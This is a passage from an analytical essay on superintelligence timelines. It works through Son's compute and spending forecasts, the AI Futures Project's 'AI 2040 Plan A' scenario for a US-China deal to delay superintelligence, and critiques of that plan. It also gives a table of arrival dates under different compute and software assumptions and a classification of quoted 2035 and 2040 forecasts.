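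The 3,000 GW of power is hard to reconcile with spending of $5 trillion a year. At Huang's $50 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $150 trillion, or thirty years of spending at that rate. Even at the price implied by Son's 2024 figures, it would take more than thirteen years, so the world would have to start spending $5 trillion a year almost immediately to reach 3,000 GW by 2040.

The new forecast doesn't replace his 2035 date. Ono (2026), in *Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward*, quotes him calling the 2040 economy "the world of superintelligence", which suggests he expects superintelligence to exist before then.

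### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China could agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, it would otherwise arrive in 2030. The group calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that its authors see only a 5 to 20% chance that something like it will happen.

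In the scenario described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two governments reach a deal around 2029. Each declares its chips, and developers everywhere temporarily stop training new models. Inspectors then trace about 98.5% of existing chips and move them into data centres that both countries can audit.

Training resumes in the early 2030s under a limit on AI's abilities that both countries raise together. Companies have to publish their algorithms, and governments can ban any they consider dangerous. Most progress is supposed to come from larger training runs, since regulators can monitor those more easily than new ideas. In the mid-2030s, developers stop at AI that matches the best human experts and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

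*Plan A by AI 2040* sets loose limits on hardware. It caps growth in the production of chips and robots at fourfold a year, and limits the United States to 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, about 100 times what the whole world will have at the end of 2026. The delay therefore depends almost entirely on limiting what developers do with the chips.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* supports a delay long enough for safety research, but gives three main reasons for thinking that a much longer one would be dangerous. Arms treaties tend to collapse after a few decades at most. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might build a dangerous AI in a little over ten years. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous systems will eventually need so little hardware that inspectors can't find it.

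Even the scenario's date of around 2040 is partly a storytelling choice. People give trusted AIs control of the most dangerous government powers around then, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Astral Codex Ten says this short gap is "just for narrative flow" and that the AIs should take until 2100 if they need it.

#### If the deal breaks down

Tom Davidson's main objection to Plan A, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, is that it would make a failed deal more dangerous. Developers would hold back software from about 2030, but the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, a transition that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed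 in 2040.

*Plan A by AI 2040* proposes putting China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival country could easily destroy them. Davidson doubts that either government would do so, because it would lose its own data centres in return. He would rather they stop building hardware and let software improve slowly, since adding chips later is easier than persuading countries to destroy them. *Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether a faster intelligence explosion is necessarily riskier, because people would have used the delay to learn more about making AI safe.

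One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement made a related objection, arguing that governments are much better at controlling factories than ideas. The reader proposed dismantling the chip industry, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. Gundlach and colleagues' research gives this some support, because if the largest gains from algorithms appear only at large scale, a shortage of chips would slow software too. Another reader feared that someone would publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Neither Plan A nor a chip ban would protect much against that.

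#### Whether countries would agree

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan gives countries no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, China wants to allow a new training method and American regulators want to ban it, so the two leaders bargain and threaten each other until they agree. The essay also argues that China would probably reject the plan's intrusive inspections, since it may not believe it is falling behind. One of the plan's authors replied that even handling disputes case by case would be better than the present race. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the countries hosting the data centres would also make demands.

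A commenter on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* thought millions of AIs as able as top experts would lead to superintelligence within a few years, whatever the rules. A defender of the plan replied that a secret project had about a 10% chance of reaching top-expert level before 2040, and that the deal had about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening by then. If there is a 5 to 20% chance of a deal and half of such deals last, the chance that this plan delays superintelligence until 2040 is 2.5 to 10%.

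The deal might also come too late. When *AI 2040* was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, before the agreement in the scenario. Since November, the group's forecasters have expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. For the plan to work as written, governments would probably have to act at least two years earlier than they do in the scenario.

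### Which assumptions give which date

The waiting-time formula shows what someone has to assume for superintelligence to arrive in 2035 or 2040 if nobody deliberately delays it. The table below starts at the end of 2026 with a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. The gap is the effective compute needed for superintelligence divided by the effective compute of that run. Gaps of 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million roughly match Cotra's genome, medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors, adjusted for algorithmic progress since 2020, although she chose those anchors for transformative AI.

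Compute follows one of three paths:

- **Fast:** it grows fourfold a year throughout.
- **Slowing:** it grows fourfold a year until the end of 2030, then 1.5-fold as chips improve but spending stays flat.
- **Stalled:** spending stops growing now, so compute grows only 1.5-fold a year.

The "steady" software column assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year whatever happens to chips. In the last column, software progress slows in proportion to the slowdown in compute growth, as in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model. When compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, algorithms improve about 1.4-fold.

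| Gap | Compute growth | No software gains | Steady software gains | Software slows with compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000× | Fast | 2031 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 1,000× | Slowing | 2034 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 1,000× | Stalled | 2044 | 2031 | 2036 |
| 100,000× | Fast | 2035 | 2031 | 2031 |
| 100,000× | Slowing | 2045 | 2032 | 2033 |
| 100,000× | Stalled | 2055 | 2034 | 2042 |
| 10 million× | Fast | 2038 | 2033 | 2033 |
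| 10 million× | Slowing | 2057 | 2035 | 2039 |
| 10 million× | Stalled | 2066 | 2037 | 2049 |

The 2039 date is based on effective compute growing twelvefold a year until the end of 2030, or about 20,000-fold in total. The remaining factor of about 480 takes another eight and a half years at the slower rate of about 2.1-fold a year.

A gap of 1,000 closes by about 2030 if software keeps improving and spending doesn't stall. A forecast of 2035 can come from assuming a gap of 10 million with steady software gains, or a gap of 100,000 with an immediate stall in spending. A gap of 1,000 also lasts until 2036 if spending stalls now and software progress slows with it. A forecast of about 2040 generally requires a very large gap and slower progress in both hardware and software.

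The column with no software gains also contains dates near 2035 and 2040, but algorithms have kept improving for years, so a forecast that leaves out those gains is hard to defend. The later dates on the fast path are also doubtful, because compute can hardly keep quadrupling every year after 2030 unless AI has already transformed the economy.

The table also leaves out any further speed-up from AI doing AI research. Suppose AI doubles the logarithmic rate of software progress, so algorithms improve ninefold a year instead of threefold. With a gap of 10 million and slowing compute, the date moves from 2035 to 2031. Anyone who defends 2035 or 2040 on the basis of compute therefore has to explain why the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic will fade, or why the gap is larger than 10 million.

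Someone could also defend a late date by denying that enough compute would produce superintelligence, but they couldn't then use chip trends to justify choosing 2035 over 2045.

### What kind of date each one is

Some of the 2035 and 2040 dates that people quote come from hardware calculations, while others are personal judgements, old median estimates or policy targets.

Two of the 2040 dates come from earlier compute models. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive by 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model, with his original settings, put AGI at 2040, close to the median of 2043 that Crox started from.

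| Date | Forecast | Event | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | The Uncertain Future, 2009 | Hardware for a detailed brain simulation | Hardware calculation |
| 2035 | Son, 2024 | AI 10,000 times smarter than a person | Round-number judgement |
| 2035 | Hinton, 2025 | "A good chance" of superintelligence by then | Round-number judgement |
| 2040 | Moravec, 1999 | AGI | Hardware calculation |
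| 2040 | Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012–13 | Human-level AI | Old median |
| 2040 | Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | Old median |
| 2040 | Davidson's model, 2023 | AGI | Old model result |
| 2040 | Son, 2026 | AI makes up 20% of world GDP | Round-number judgement |
| 2040 | Plan A, 2026 | Superintelligence after a deliberate delay | Policy target |

None of the hardware calculations in the table gives a date for superintelligence. The Uncertain Future's 2035 was for a computer running at 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, an estimate of the speed needed to simulate a brain. AI companies had clusters that fast by 2024, but Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate was much higher, at 10<sup>22</sup>. Moravec's 2040 was for AGI. Son's 2035 isn't a hardware calculation, because he didn't derive it from the chips and gigawatts he listed.

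The old medians need the most care because they are easily mistaken for current forecasts. Müller and Bostrom asked their question before large language models existed. Cotra's statements in 2026 suggest she now expects much faster progress, and Davidson's model gives 2030 when run with measured growth rates.

New evidence should also affect these dates differently. A sharp fall in chip production in 2027 would be a reason to move the updated result from Davidson's model later, but not Hinton's estimate. It could even help Plan A, because governments would have fewer chips to track and a smaller stockpile to worry about if the deal failed.
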